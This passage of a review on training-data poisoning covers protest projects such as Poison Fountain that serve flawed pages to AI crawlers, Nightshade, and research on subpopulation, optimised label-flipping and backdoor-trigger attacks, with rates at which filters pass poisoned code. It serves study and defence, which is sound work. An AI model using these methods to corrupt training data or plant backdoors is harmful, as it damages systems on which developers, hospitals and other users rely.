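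The best-known project of this kind is Poison Fountain, which attracted press attention in January 2026. According to Futurism, the project endorses on its website the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and declares, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A member told The Register that the people behind it work for major American AI companies, and that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide. The project's declared goal is plainly general degradation, since it specifies neither a victim nor a false belief that the model should acquire.

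The method relies on crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to download web pages. Website owners add hidden links to the poisoned material or set up their servers to pass crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain. It generates a new page of faulty code or text for each request. The organisers aim to serve a terabyte of this material a day by the end of 2026.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of these pages in August 2026 and had three people check a sample of 322 by hand. In 68% of the sample, they found broken logic, invented facts, or calls to software functions that don't exist or don't work the way the code uses them. One program had two branches swapped, so it wrote nothing when it had data and tried to write when it had none. One news story reported a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. About a third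 of the sample had no defect that the checkers could find, and a model could presumably learn from those pages as well as from any others.

Very little of this material has turned up in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many AI developers build their training sets. Zhang and colleagues found 14 pages from Poison Fountain in the archive's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, all from the site of the project's own developer. The one independent website they identified as passing on the poison wasn't in the archive. But AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what those collect, so the total amount collected could be far higher. The organisers' figure of a terabyte a day doesn't show how much poison reaches training sets, because it would measure how much crawlers download and not how much of it AI developers use.

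Poisoned pages that get into an archive must still pass through filters, since developers discard most of what they collect. Zhang and colleagues ran the pages through several public filtering procedures. The procedure for code accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs, against 95.0% of ordinary programs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It checks whether a file looks like proper code but not whether the program does what it should. However, it takes code from shared repositories rather than web pages, so Poison Fountain's code would have to get into a repository first. Three procedures for text accepted 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the project's prose. Most of the rejections came from a rule about the proportion of words that contain letters, which also rejects much genuine technical documentation.

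Nobody has publicly shown that Poison Fountain has damaged a model. Zhang and colleagues, whose November 2026 study is the most thorough examination of the project so far, didn't train a model on its output. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) does describe language models trained on data that was partly gibberish or that switched between languages, and reports that their sensitivity depended on their size and on how far training had progressed. But gibberish is a different sort of poison from plausible code with a mistake in it. Other researchers have planted backdoors in language models with a few hundred documents, but that is a much narrower goal than making the whole model worse.

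The movement also looks smaller than its rhetoric suggests. Zhang and colleagues read the project's Reddit forum, which had 306 discussions between February and June 2026, and found that the developer had written more than half of the posts whose author they could identify. Across the 25 forums they studied, only 151 of the 3,312 posts about actions against AI concerned data poisoning (they counted artists' tools such as Nightshade separately).

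Some people who share the protesters' complaints still object to their method. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that the big AI companies filter their data heavily, while hospitals, banks and government agencies often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. The protesters can't choose who trains on their poisoned data, and the developers they most want to hurt may be the best protected against it.

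### Making scraped data expensive or risky to use

Some website owners have the more modest aim of getting AI companies to stop taking their material or to pay for it. They can use degradation as a threat without carrying it out very often.

The simplest tools waste a crawler's time. *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025) describes a free feature from the internet company Cloudflare that leads unwanted crawlers into a maze of computer-generated pages. Cloudflare prefers this to blocking them because blocking alerts a crawler's operators that it has been detected. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar tool, Iocaine, on their own crawler. The crawler finished an ordinary test site after 395 requests, but in Iocaine's maze it found more than four new addresses for every page it fetched, and 5,053 were still waiting when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. The pages don't need to contain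 falsehoods, because whoever collects them has to download, store and discard them whether or not a model ever learns from them. Some can still end up in training data. After searching more than 443 million documents, Zhang and colleagues found a page of nonsense from a tool called Nepenthes in FineWeb, a public training collection.

Other tools warn crawlers away from the poison. *Discourse Poison Fountain* is an add-on for discussion forums that inserts hidden links to poisoned pages. By default it also lists those pages in the file that marks parts of a site as off limits to crawlers, so it punishes only crawlers that ignore the file. In the Hacker News discussion *Poison Fountain*, one commenter sees the larger project similarly, as a kind of copy protection that gives real data to companies that pay and poison to companies that steal. Another replies that the project's own statement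 doesn't sound like that. The reply seems right, since the group wants to damage machine intelligence and isn't offering companies a licence.

The most widely used tool of this type is Nightshade, which artists use to make changes to a picture that people can hardly see but that mislead an image generator trained on it. Its developers, at the University of Chicago, say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures costly enough that companies will license them instead, not to break models. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, suggests seeing data poisoning as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users, not merely as a technical nuisance.

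Nightshade falls between the two goals. Each poisoned picture attacks one concept, so that a model asked for a dog might draw a cat, and according to Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 100 such pictures can corrupt a prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. This is targeted manipulation by the definition used here, but an artist who uploads such a picture doesn't care whether the model can draw dogs. If many artists poison many concepts, the model becomes unreliable in general, although each artist has attacked only a small part of it.

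A related technique makes pictures "unlearnable". The owner adds a different pattern of faint noise to each class of picture, and the model learns to recognise the noise because that is easier than learning what the pictures show. It then does well in training but badly on pictures without the noise. The owner wants the data to be useless to the developer, and doesn't need the model to give any particular answer.

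Neither method has proved dependable. Zhang and colleagues cite later work which found that protective changes to images weaken when developers adapt their training, or even just enlarge the pictures first. Simple steps such as compressing the images can also remove much of the noise that makes data unlearnable. Even when the noise survives, unlearnable data may keep one artist's work out of a model without making the model noticeably worse, because a developer with plenty of untreated pictures can still train on those. Developers also have the advantage of moving second, since they can try new ways of cleaning a picture for years after the artist publishes it.

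The tools may still have some value as a deterrent, because a developer who has to detect and clean suspicious pictures already bears some of the expense that Nightshade's developers wanted to impose. There is little evidence, however, that this expense is high enough to make anyone buy a licence.

### Destroying trust

A model that people have stopped trusting is of little use even if it is usually right. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion says that a loss of trust in language models "cannot come soon enough". Another argues that even a temporary setback would allow more time for stronger action against AI.

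Microsoft quickly withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users corrupted it to make it say outrageous things. The case shows that an owner may shut down a whole system because of one kind of bad output. It is weaker evidence that attackers seek general degradation, since these users wanted outrageous statements, not errors on every subject.

A more recent stunt also used a specific falsehood. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers posted a ridiculous story about Donald Trump dying of rabies. For a while, the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo presented it as true. Such summaries usually draw on current web pages, so the posts may never have entered any model's training data. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that he expects people to rely less on AI for information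 as the web fills with unreliable material. If he is right, a group that wants to destroy trust in AI may achieve more with one memorable false answer than with many unremarkable ones.

### Slow sabotage and denial of service

Degradation can be slow sabotage, where a model loses a few points of accuracy but stays in use, or denial of service, where it becomes so bad that its owner withdraws it. A skin-lesion classifier that gets 87% of cases right instead of 90% would probably stay in use, especially if its developers had never trained a clean version to compare it with. No hospital would use one that got only 60% right. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also lists denial of service separately from sabotage of the training process, although its attack works through malicious software, not data.

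The motives call for different amounts of damage, and they differ in what happens if the developer discovers the poison.

| Motive | Damage the attacker needs | What happens if the developer finds the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Get a protective system switched off | Errors so frequent that the owner gives up | The attack fails if the owner can retrain on clean data |
| Set back a rival | A few points of accuracy, for as long as possible | The rival recovers but has lost time and money |
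| Weaken a military system | Errors that nobody sees before the system is in use | The attack fails |
| Destroy trust | Errors that the public notices | Publicity may help the attacker |
| Protest | Some visible effect, or just the threat of one | Publicity may help the attacker |
| Raise the cost of cleaning data | Enough poison that developers have to filter | The developer has to pay for filtering, which was the aim |
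| Deter unlicensed use | A credible risk to anyone who takes the data | The developer may avoid that source in future |

The table weakens one of the main arguments for treating targeted manipulation as the greater danger. NIST says that standard measures can usually detect degradation. Detection matters a great deal to a rival or an army, but it hardly matters to someone who wants publicity or wants to make data more expensive to use. An AI company that announced it had found and removed Poison Fountain's pages would confirm that the project had cost it money.

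The same table also shows how much the word "degradation" covers. A spammer who wants a filter switched off needs to do a lot of damage quickly, so a defence that limits the loss to three points defeats the attack completely. A military opponent might consider an unnoticed three-point loss a success.

### What the known incidents show about motives

People who consider targeted manipulation the greater danger can reply that confirmed attackers mostly wanted something specific. The Gmail campaigns served particular spammers, the VirusTotal uploads concerned one family of ransomware, and the Reddit group spread one story about one man. Even the users who attacked Tay wanted a certain kind of output. The examples supporting the degradation view are a laboratory attack on a spam filter, an intern whose attack didn't use data, and a protest project with no demonstrated victim.

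This is good evidence about people who attack for money, who are probably the most common kind of attacker. It is also fairly good evidence that denial of service through training data is rare. If poisoning had ruined a widely used model, its customers would have noticed, and the story would have been hard to keep quiet.

It reveals much less about slow sabotage. A model that is two points worse than it should have been looks like one trained on carelessly prepared data, which developers have plenty of. They would clean up what they could and retrain, and nobody would record an attack. Supporters of the degradation view can't treat this lack of records as evidence for it, though, because a targeted attack on a single loan application would also go unrecorded.

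Past incidents can also be a poor guide to current motives. The Gmail and VirusTotal attackers had to reach one company's system, and they had a commercial or criminal reason to do so. Since then, AI companies have begun collecting text and pictures from millions of people, some of whom object, and anyone with a website can now easily serve poisoned data to a crawler. Many of these people are not trying to make a model give a particular answer. So far they have shown that they are willing to try poisoning, but not that they can make a large model worse.

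## The view that the two goals cannot be cleanly separated

An attacker who wants the skin-lesion classifier to call one melanoma benign clearly has a target. A second attacker might want this for all melanomas with little pigment, a third for all melanomas, and a fourth might want wrong answers on lesions of every kind. The fourth wants degradation, but it's hard to say where in this series the goal changes. The third attack looks like targeted manipulation, because the model still classifies moles correctly and the attacker chose all of its new errors. But the model is also useless to a dermatologist, which would satisfy someone who wanted degradation.

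The formal definition of targeted manipulation lets the average loss rise by at most a small allowance $\tau$. Targeting a larger group requires a larger $\tau$, and no particular value marks the point where $\tau$ stops being small. People who hold this view therefore treat the two goals as the ends of a range. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) calls them "two extreme poisoning goals" and describes an attack on a group as more realistic than either.

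### Two questions that later became one

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on learning systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors by the kind of failure the attacker wants and, separately, by how many inputs it should affect. In an integrity attack, the system lets something harmful through. In an availability attack, it produces so many false positives and false negatives that nobody can use it. They described the breadth of an attack as a continuous spectrum from "targeted", meaning one input or a few, to "indiscriminate", meaning a very general class of inputs.

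In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) linked availability mainly to false alarms, such as a filter blocking legitimate mail. They also said that the two questions are independent, which gives four combinations.

| | Harmful mail gets through (integrity) | The filter blocks legitimate mail (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | A spammer trains the filter to accept one particular advertisement | A contractor trains the filter to block a competitor's bid |
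| Indiscriminate | A spammer has many versions of an advertisement and needs the filter to accept any one of them | A spammer trains the filter to block ordinary mail of every sort |

A spammer who wants one advertisement accepted can first send harmless messages that use the same words. In the 2010 paper's example, the advertisement reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and the harmless message reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words a message contains can't distinguish the two. Nelson and colleagues' focused and dictionary attacks both block legitimate mail, so both are availability attacks and differ only in breadth.

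Later classifications mostly merged the two questions. Vassilev and colleagues classify a poisoning attack as an availability or an integrity violation largely by its breadth, and their diagram shows the two kinds of violation as separate circles. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also treats "indiscriminate" and "availability" as names for the same goal, although it lists an attack's scope as a separate property.

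Some attacks fit the merged scheme badly. The focused attack becomes an integrity violation only because it blocks one email instead of thousands. The spammers who attacked Gmail wanted one kind of error on a very large amount of mail, which fits neither of the scheme's two categories well. Vassilev and colleagues list under availability an attack that Barreno and colleagues' terms would make an integrity attack. It targets the detectors that protect industrial control systems. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is retraining, and the detector later misses real attacks.

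### Poisoning one group

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced an attack that falls between degrading a model and steering it. Their attacker can't see the training set and can only add examples to it, but has other data of the same kind.

The attacker first chooses a group of inputs to target. If the data include details such as age or education, the attacker can define the group by those details. Otherwise, the attacker trains a separate model and clusters examples that this model represents in similar ways. The attacker then takes examples from the chosen group, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the victim's training data.

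To attack a group with $m$ examples in the training set, the attacker adds $\alpha m$ false ones, where $\alpha$ was 0.5, 1 or 2 in the experiments. With $\alpha=1$, attacking a group that makes up 1% of the data takes false examples equal to 1% of the data. Attacking half of the population takes 50%, and attacking everyone takes as many false examples as there are true ones. The narrow attack needs far fewer false examples in total, but the same number per member of the group.

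The table gives results for $\alpha=1$, averaged over the five worst-hit groups out of 100. Where the researchers tried two networks, it gives results for the larger one.

| Data and task | Accuracy on clean data | Wrong labels added, roughly | Rise in error within the group | Rise in error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ten classes of photograph | 86.3% | 181 | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
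| UTKFace: gender from a photograph of a face | 96.3% | 38 | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| UCI Adult: whether a person earns over $50,000 | 83.7% | 45 | 34.3 points | 1.4 points |
| IMDB: whether a film review is positive | 91.3% | 136 | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

These are large effects for so few labels. The 181 false examples in CIFAR-10 equal about 0.7% of the 25,000 training images. The larger networks were usually easier to attack, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest this is because they learn more rules specific to one group.

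However, an attacker targeting a particular group can't count on results like these, because the researchers picked the worst-hit groups after the attacks. When they chose groups by personal details, the damage was usually smaller. For example, accuracy on the income task fell from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school, even with $\alpha=2$. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* reports that groups still differ widely in vulnerability when the attacker uses stronger methods that change inputs as well as labels.

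The last column matters most for the third view. Each of the five CIFAR-10 groups makes up about 0.7% of the images, so a 61.6-point rise in error within one of them lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.4 points. The 1.3-point rise elsewhere applies to the other 99.3% of images, so roughly three quarters of the lost accuracy is on images the attacker meant to leave alone. Some of this could be ordinary variation between training runs, since accuracy outside the group rose by 0.3 points in one experiment with a smaller network. But if most of it is real, an attack intended for one group caused more errors outside that group than within it.

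### A limit on automatic defences

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no automatic defence can always protect a learner that, like the hypothetical lender's model, gives everyone in a group the same answer and bases it only on that group's labels.

If the training set has $n$ examples in $k$ groups, the smallest group has at most $n/k$ of them. The attacker adds a copy of each of that group's examples with the opposite label. The data now contain two equally large sets of labels for the same people, with nothing to show which set is genuine, so the learner can't do better than guess about them. With 1,000 examples and five groups, 200 copies are always enough. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 copies are enough more than 99% of the time.

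Real models are less exposed than this. The theorem lets the attacker choose the smallest group, which may not be one anybody wants to harm. Real models also learn from cases outside the group, and no group's accuracy fell to zero in the experiments, even with $\alpha=2$. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that use human knowledge. A hospital could collect trusted photographs of each known type of melanoma and test the model on each type separately. It would have to think of the right types, though, and a group found by a clustering program may not match any category a doctor uses.

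### Widening one attack from one picture to all of them

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tested a single method across the whole range between the two goals. The method slightly changes training images but leaves their labels correct. It simulates the next few training steps to find changes that would move the model towards the attacker's goal. That goal is a separate part of the calculation, so the researchers could replace it and keep the rest.

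They began with single targets in CIFAR-10. With 1% of the training images altered, the model gave the target picture the chosen wrong label in 40% to 90% of attempts, depending on the network and the classes involved. They then tried four broader goals:

- more than ten altered versions of one picture
- five different objects
- every picture of a bird
- every picture of any kind

The attack could still reach double-digit success rates on the first two, but it raised the error rate by only a few percentage points on the last two. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the altered images have to satisfy many more constraints when the goal covers many pictures.

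This is good evidence that control weakens as the target widens, but the total harm may not shrink. The researchers counted successful attempts for the narrow goals and additional errors for the broad ones. An increase of three percentage points would mean 300 more errors on the 10,000 test images, while a perfect attack on one image causes a single error.

The similarity of the targets also matters. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues used an existing targeted attack on 30 CIFAR-10 pictures at once, with 500 altered training images. On average, it succeeded on 13.4% of the pictures when they came from the same cluster and 7.2% when they were chosen at random from the same class. An attacker can therefore widen a target more easily by adding similar pictures than unrelated ones. *Fragile Giants* (2024) makes a related distinction between attacks on a known set of inputs and attacks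 on a whole distribution, which includes inputs the attacker has never seen.

### Choosing the faulty model first

Most attackers in the literature start with a goal and look for data that serve it. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, by Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), the attacker first chooses a complete model with the desired fault and then looks for data that will make training produce that model. The second step is the same whether the chosen model misclassifies one group or is wrong on 10% of all cases.

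In that step, the attacker trains a model on the data assembled so far and looks for the example where this model's loss exceeds the faulty model's loss by the most. The attacker adds this example to the data and repeats the process. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so each addition tends to bring the trained model closer to the faulty one.

The theorem measures the remaining gap $\varepsilon$ as the largest amount by which the trained model's loss exceeds the faulty model's loss on any possible example. After $T$ additions, the gap is at most

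$$\varepsilon=\frac{L(\theta^{*};D)-L(\theta(D);D)+r(T)}{\gamma T}$$

Here $\theta^{*}$ is the faulty model, $\theta(D)$ is the model that clean training produces, and $L$ is the total loss on the clean data. $r(T)$ grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $T$, and $\gamma$ is a constant for the task and the faulty model. The difference between the two losses measures how much worse the faulty model fits the clean data. A model that is wrong about one small group usually fits most of the data well, so producing it should usually take less poison than producing one that is wrong everywhere. But the formula depends only on the model the attacker chose and has no term for the attacker's goal.

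Suya and colleagues tested the method on simple linear classifiers. The table shows some of their results for one of these, the support vector machine, and lists the added examples both as a number and as a share of the clean training set.

| Goal and data | Examples added | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassify one group of low earners (UCI Adult) | 1,866 (12%) | 100% to 0.5% on that group |
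| General errors (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 1,737 (13%) | 98.9% to 94.6% overall |
| General errors (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 6,192 (48%) | 98.9% to 85.9% overall |
| General errors (photographs of dogs and fish) | 169 (9%) | 98.5% to 71.7% overall |

Degrading the dog-and-fish classifier by 27 points took a smaller share of poison than making the income classifier fail on one group. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ greatly. The dog-and-fish set has only 1,800 training images, each described by 2,048 numbers, which probably makes the model easier to mislead. Still, the comparison shows that a narrow goal doesn't always need less poison than a broad one, and that the share needed can depend as much on the data as on the goal.

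The attacker in these experiments had great advantages, including full knowledge of the training data and the freedom to add any example. The theorem applies only to models whose loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single lowest valley, and the loss of large neural networks isn't convex. The method also doesn't specify how to find the best faulty model, so Suya and colleagues used a rule of thumb. They calculated that an attacker would need at least about 1,667 added examples to reach almost the same model of the low earners, but a different model with the same fault might take fewer.

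### What still differs at the two ends

People who keep the distinction can accept all of this, because a loan applicant and a protester can use the same method and still have different goals. In Suya and colleagues' method, the attacker's goal determines which faulty model the attacker chooses.

The effort required usually differs too. Huang and colleagues found in experiments that the same poisoning budget gives strong control over one picture but weak control over all of them. Label flipping also takes more false examples as the targeted group grows.

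The defences also differ. Huang and colleagues point out that the victim of a targeted attack doesn't know which input to check. Vassilev and colleagues recommend defending against degradation by removing suspicious training examples and using training methods that limit their influence. For targeted poisoning, they put more emphasis on controlling who can change the data and recording where it came from.

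In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed adding randomness to the learner, but only as a defence against targeted attacks. Such an attack depends on which side of the model's boundary a few inputs fall on, so a small random shift in the boundary can undo it. The researchers called their ideas about defence speculative and warned that randomness would cause some errors of its own. Chornomaz and colleagues later proved that a learner needs randomness to withstand targeted poisoning, which gives the idea some theoretical support.

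Attacks on groups are harder to match with a defence. Jagielski and colleagues tried TRIM, a defence against degradation that repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples with the highest loss. On the face data with $\alpha=2$, it removed a 48-point rise in error for one group, but for another group the rise grew from 24 points to 26. TRIM can fail when false examples outnumber true ones within a group, because the model learns the false labels. The true examples then have the highest loss, and TRIM discards them.

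The reply is therefore convincing about attacks on one input or on all inputs, but much less so about attacks on groups. A developer told that an attack is "targeted" may expect accuracy elsewhere to be unaffected, but the CIFAR-10 results show that this can be wrong. The label "degradation" can also mislead, because an attacker with no particular victim in mind may still do most of the harm to one group, for example by making a model stop recognising a rare disease.

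## How much accuracy a small share of wrong labels can cost

Researchers have tested poisoning on very different shares of the training data, which makes their results hard to compare. The damage ratio puts them on one scale by dividing the percentage points of test accuracy a model loses by the percentage of its training examples that the attacker poisons. If an attacker flips 5% of the labels and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the damage ratio is 2.

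Published ratios range from almost zero to about 18. The highest is for the spam filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked in 2008. Most of the low ratios come from attackers who flip labels at random, and most of the high ones from attackers who also change or invent inputs.

### The ceiling for an ideal learner

Suppose a learner considers every rule of some type and picks the one that gets the fewest training examples wrong. Let $e(h)$ be the share of the clean training examples that a rule $h$ gets wrong, and let $e'(h)$ be the share it gets wrong after an attacker has changed a fraction $\eta$ of them. Changing one example can change a rule's number of errors by at most one, so $e(h)$ and $e'(h)$ differ by at most $\eta$. If $h^{*}$ is the best rule on the clean data and $h'$ is the rule the learner picks, then

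$$e(h')\;\le\; e'(h')+\eta\;\le\; e'(h^{*})+\eta\;\le\; e(h^{*})+2\eta$$

The middle step holds because the learner picked $h'$ for having the fewest errors on the poisoned data. The excess error is therefore at most $2\eta$, and the damage ratio is at most 2. This result is about the training set, but it carries over to new cases if the learner has enough data for a rule's training error to be close to its error in general.

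The factor of two arises because each flipped label takes a correct answer away from the good rule and gives one to the bad rule. An attacker who adds false examples without changing the existing ones gives the bad rule extra correct answers but takes none away from the good rule, so the loss of accuracy is at most one point for each 1% added.

In the earlier example of a hypothetical lender whose records all agreed within each group, the attacker flipped 101 labels (1.01% of the data) and lowered accuracy by 2 points. The damage ratio was 1.98, very close to the ceiling for flips.

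Suppose instead that each of the lender's 50 groups still has 200 past borrowers, but they split 101 to 99, with repayment slightly more common in some groups and default in others. Flipping two majority labels in a group reverses its split. With 100 flips, or 1% of the data, the attacker can therefore reverse the prediction for every future applicant. Accuracy falls only from 50.5% to 49.5%, a damage ratio of 1, because the original predictions were hardly better than guesses.

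If the labels in each group split 110 to 90, flipping 11 of them reverses the group's majority. Doing this in every group takes 5.5% of the labels and lowers accuracy from 55% to 45%, a loss of about 1.8 percentage points for each 1% of labels flipped. Groups with larger majorities take more flips to reverse but also lose more accuracy, so the loss never exceeds 2 points per 1% of labels.

If an attacker can corrupt a share $\eta$ of the training examples, no learner that gives a fixed answer to each case can guarantee an error rate below $2\eta$, even if the attacker can change only labels. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) restates the argument, which resembles Kearns and Li's. The attacker flips half of the labels on one kind of case that makes up $2\eta$ of the population, so the learner cannot tell from the data which answer is right. If it chooses wrongly, it gets every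 case of that kind wrong.

A learner that can answer at random does better, since it can toss a coin for these cases and get only half of them wrong. Blanc proved that such a learner can always keep the error close to $\eta$ when the attacker can change only labels. If the attacker can replace whole examples, and the learner doesn't know how common each kind of input is, the best achievable limit on the error is $1.5\eta$. The learner needs to answer at random only when the same case turns up many times in the data. Otherwise it can toss the coin once for each possible input, keep the results as fixed answers, and do about as well.

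### Why real training can break the ceiling

Practical training methods minimise a loss rather than the number of errors, because finding the rule with the fewest errors usually takes far too long. Most losses penalise a bad mistake more than a slight one. The support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, is typical. An example exactly on the boundary adds 1 to its loss, while one far on the wrong side might add 10. One distant example with a false label can therefore affect the boundary as much as ten examples close to it.

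Least-squares training, which penalises the square of each error, makes the problem much worse. Suppose a classifier multiplies a single measurement by a weight and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. It has 1,000 training examples, half with a measurement of +1 and the label "yes" (coded as +1), and half with a measurement of −1 and the label "no" (coded as −1). Least squares sets the weight to 1, which classifies every example correctly. If an attacker adds one example with a measurement of 2,000 and the label "no", the weight becomes slightly negative and the classifier gets all of the original 1,000 examples wrong. Training that minimised the number of errors would have kept the weight positive and misclassified only the added example.

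This attacker had to invent an implausible measurement, which a simple range check would have caught. An attacker who can only flip labels can use only the distant examples already in the data.

Memorisation can also push the error above the ceiling. A flexible model may fit every training label, including the false ones. Many rules then have no training errors, so counting errors no longer helps to choose between them. The sampling error left out of the proof becomes the main source of error.

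A simple memoriser gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. If such a model is otherwise perfect and an attacker flips 1% of its training labels at random, it should get about 1% of new cases wrong. But some training examples are the closest match for far more new cases than others. If the attacker instead flips the 1% of examples that determine the labels of 5% of new cases, the model gets that 5% wrong, a damage ratio of 5.

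Experiments show that, at least for SVMs, flipping labels close to the boundary does not do the most harm, even though those cases are the easiest to change, as in the groups that split 101 to 99.

### Random flips mostly cancel out

Suppose a careless or malicious worker flips 20% of the lender's labels at random. In a group of 200 where everyone repaid, about 160 labels are still correct, so the prediction doesn't change. In a group that splits 110 to 90, the flips shrink the expected majority from 20 records to 12, and about one such group in seven will end up with the wrong majority. If the group had 2,000 records in the same proportions, this would almost never happen. Random flips below 50% shrink the expected majority but don't reverse it, so more data can make up for them.

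With more than two classes, there is even more room for error. If a dataset has ten classes and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine, the right label remains the most common until about 90% of labels are wrong.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026) measured the effect of randomly flipping labels on three simple classifiers in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. Logistic regression and the linear SVM separate classes with straight boundaries, while the random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees. They used two standard collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten classes. The table gives the points of accuracy each classifier lost, with the damage ratio in brackets.

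| Data and classifier | Accuracy on clean data | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 (0.48) | 4.15 (0.42) | 7.05 (0.35) |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 (0.55) | 3.55 (0.36) | 4.95 (0.25) |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 (0.11) | 0.35 (0.04) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 (0.38) | 3.20 (0.32) | 5.00 (0.25) |
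| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 (1.03) | 6.60 (0.66) | 6.00 (0.30) |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 (0.14) | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.20 (0.01) |

In 17 of the 18 tests, the model lost at most one point of accuracy for each 1% of labels flipped. The loss per flipped label also shrank as the attacker flipped more labels, so flipping four times as many did much less than four times the damage.

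The small differences in the table mean little, because Khan and Abusaqer trained on 8,000 pictures, tested on 2,000 and used only one random seed. The random forest's 0.55-point drop in accuracy amounts to eleven test pictures. It was also more accurate with 20% of the clothing labels flipped than with 5%, which can only be chance.

Deep neural networks tolerate simple flips even better. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* tested label flipping with a budget of 3% and much larger training sets. A fixed rule replaced each class label with a particular other one. On MNIST, logistic regression lost 1.52 points, a ratio of about 0.5, which is close to Khan and Abusaqer's result. A small neural network lost 0.05 points, and a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, lost 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the photographs from the earlier experiments, a deeper network called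 ResNet-18 lost 0.16 points.

A model can resist scattered false labels and still learn from false labels that follow a pattern. Khan and Abusaqer also planted a backdoor by adding a small white square to 5% of the training pictures and giving them all the same label. All three classifiers then gave that label to at least 96.7% of the test pictures from other classes that had the square, while their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 0.7 points. The random forest, which random flips had hardly affected, learned the trigger perfectly on MNIST. Voting among its trees could cancel out inconsistent errors, but the backdoor examples all linked the square to the same label.

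### Flips that the attacker chooses

*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) compared random label flips with three ways of choosing which labels to flip, under the same limit on the number of flips. The first flipped the labels of the examples nearest to the decision boundary, and the second flipped those furthest from it. The third used optimisation to account for how retraining on the false labels would change the SVM. It looked for false labels that the clean model fits very poorly but that a retrained model could fit well.

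The first test used artificial data with 100 training examples, 20 of which had flipped labels. The table shows the share of test cases that the SVM got wrong. The linear version of the SVM draws a straight boundary, and a more flexible version draws a curved one.

| Pattern in the data | Boundary | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
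| Straight | Curved | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved | Straight | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved | Curved | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

In the first row, the optimised flips lowered accuracy by 20 points and the random flips by 0.1 points. A developer who tested this model only against random labelling mistakes would greatly overestimate its safety. Even so, the optimised attack's damage ratio never exceeded 1.8, just below the ceiling for an ideal learner.

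Xiao and colleagues then measured how many labels they had to flip in ten real datasets before the SVM did no better than random guessing. On every dataset, they had to flip more labels when they chose the examples nearest to the boundary than when they chose examples at random. This held for both kinds of boundary and every size of training set they tried. An SVM is built to tolerate a few mistakes near its boundary, so wrong labels there have little effect.

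Choosing which labels to flip helped most against the flexible SVM. On a dataset of DNA sequences with 200 training examples, its curved boundary failed after the optimised method flipped 17% of the labels, compared with 41% for random flipping. With a straight boundary on the same data, the optimised method needed 44% and random flipping 43%, so choosing the labels brought no benefit. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the flexible SVM is more vulnerable because its examples lie far apart in the space where it draws the boundary, and a single flip can move the boundary a long way.

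In several of these tests, flipping less than 10% of the labels made the model useless, but some of those models were wrong more than a third of the time before the attack and so had little accuracy to lose. The training sets were also tiny. As they grew from 100 to 300 examples, the share of labels the attacker had to flip stayed about the same for straight boundaries and rose for curved ones, from 12% to 19% on the DNA data.

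Xiao and colleagues also tried to find the most damaging way to flip 20 of 300 labels by checking all of the roughly $7\times10^{30}$ combinations, but gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. Their approximate method took about three seconds.

### Crafted examples against linear models

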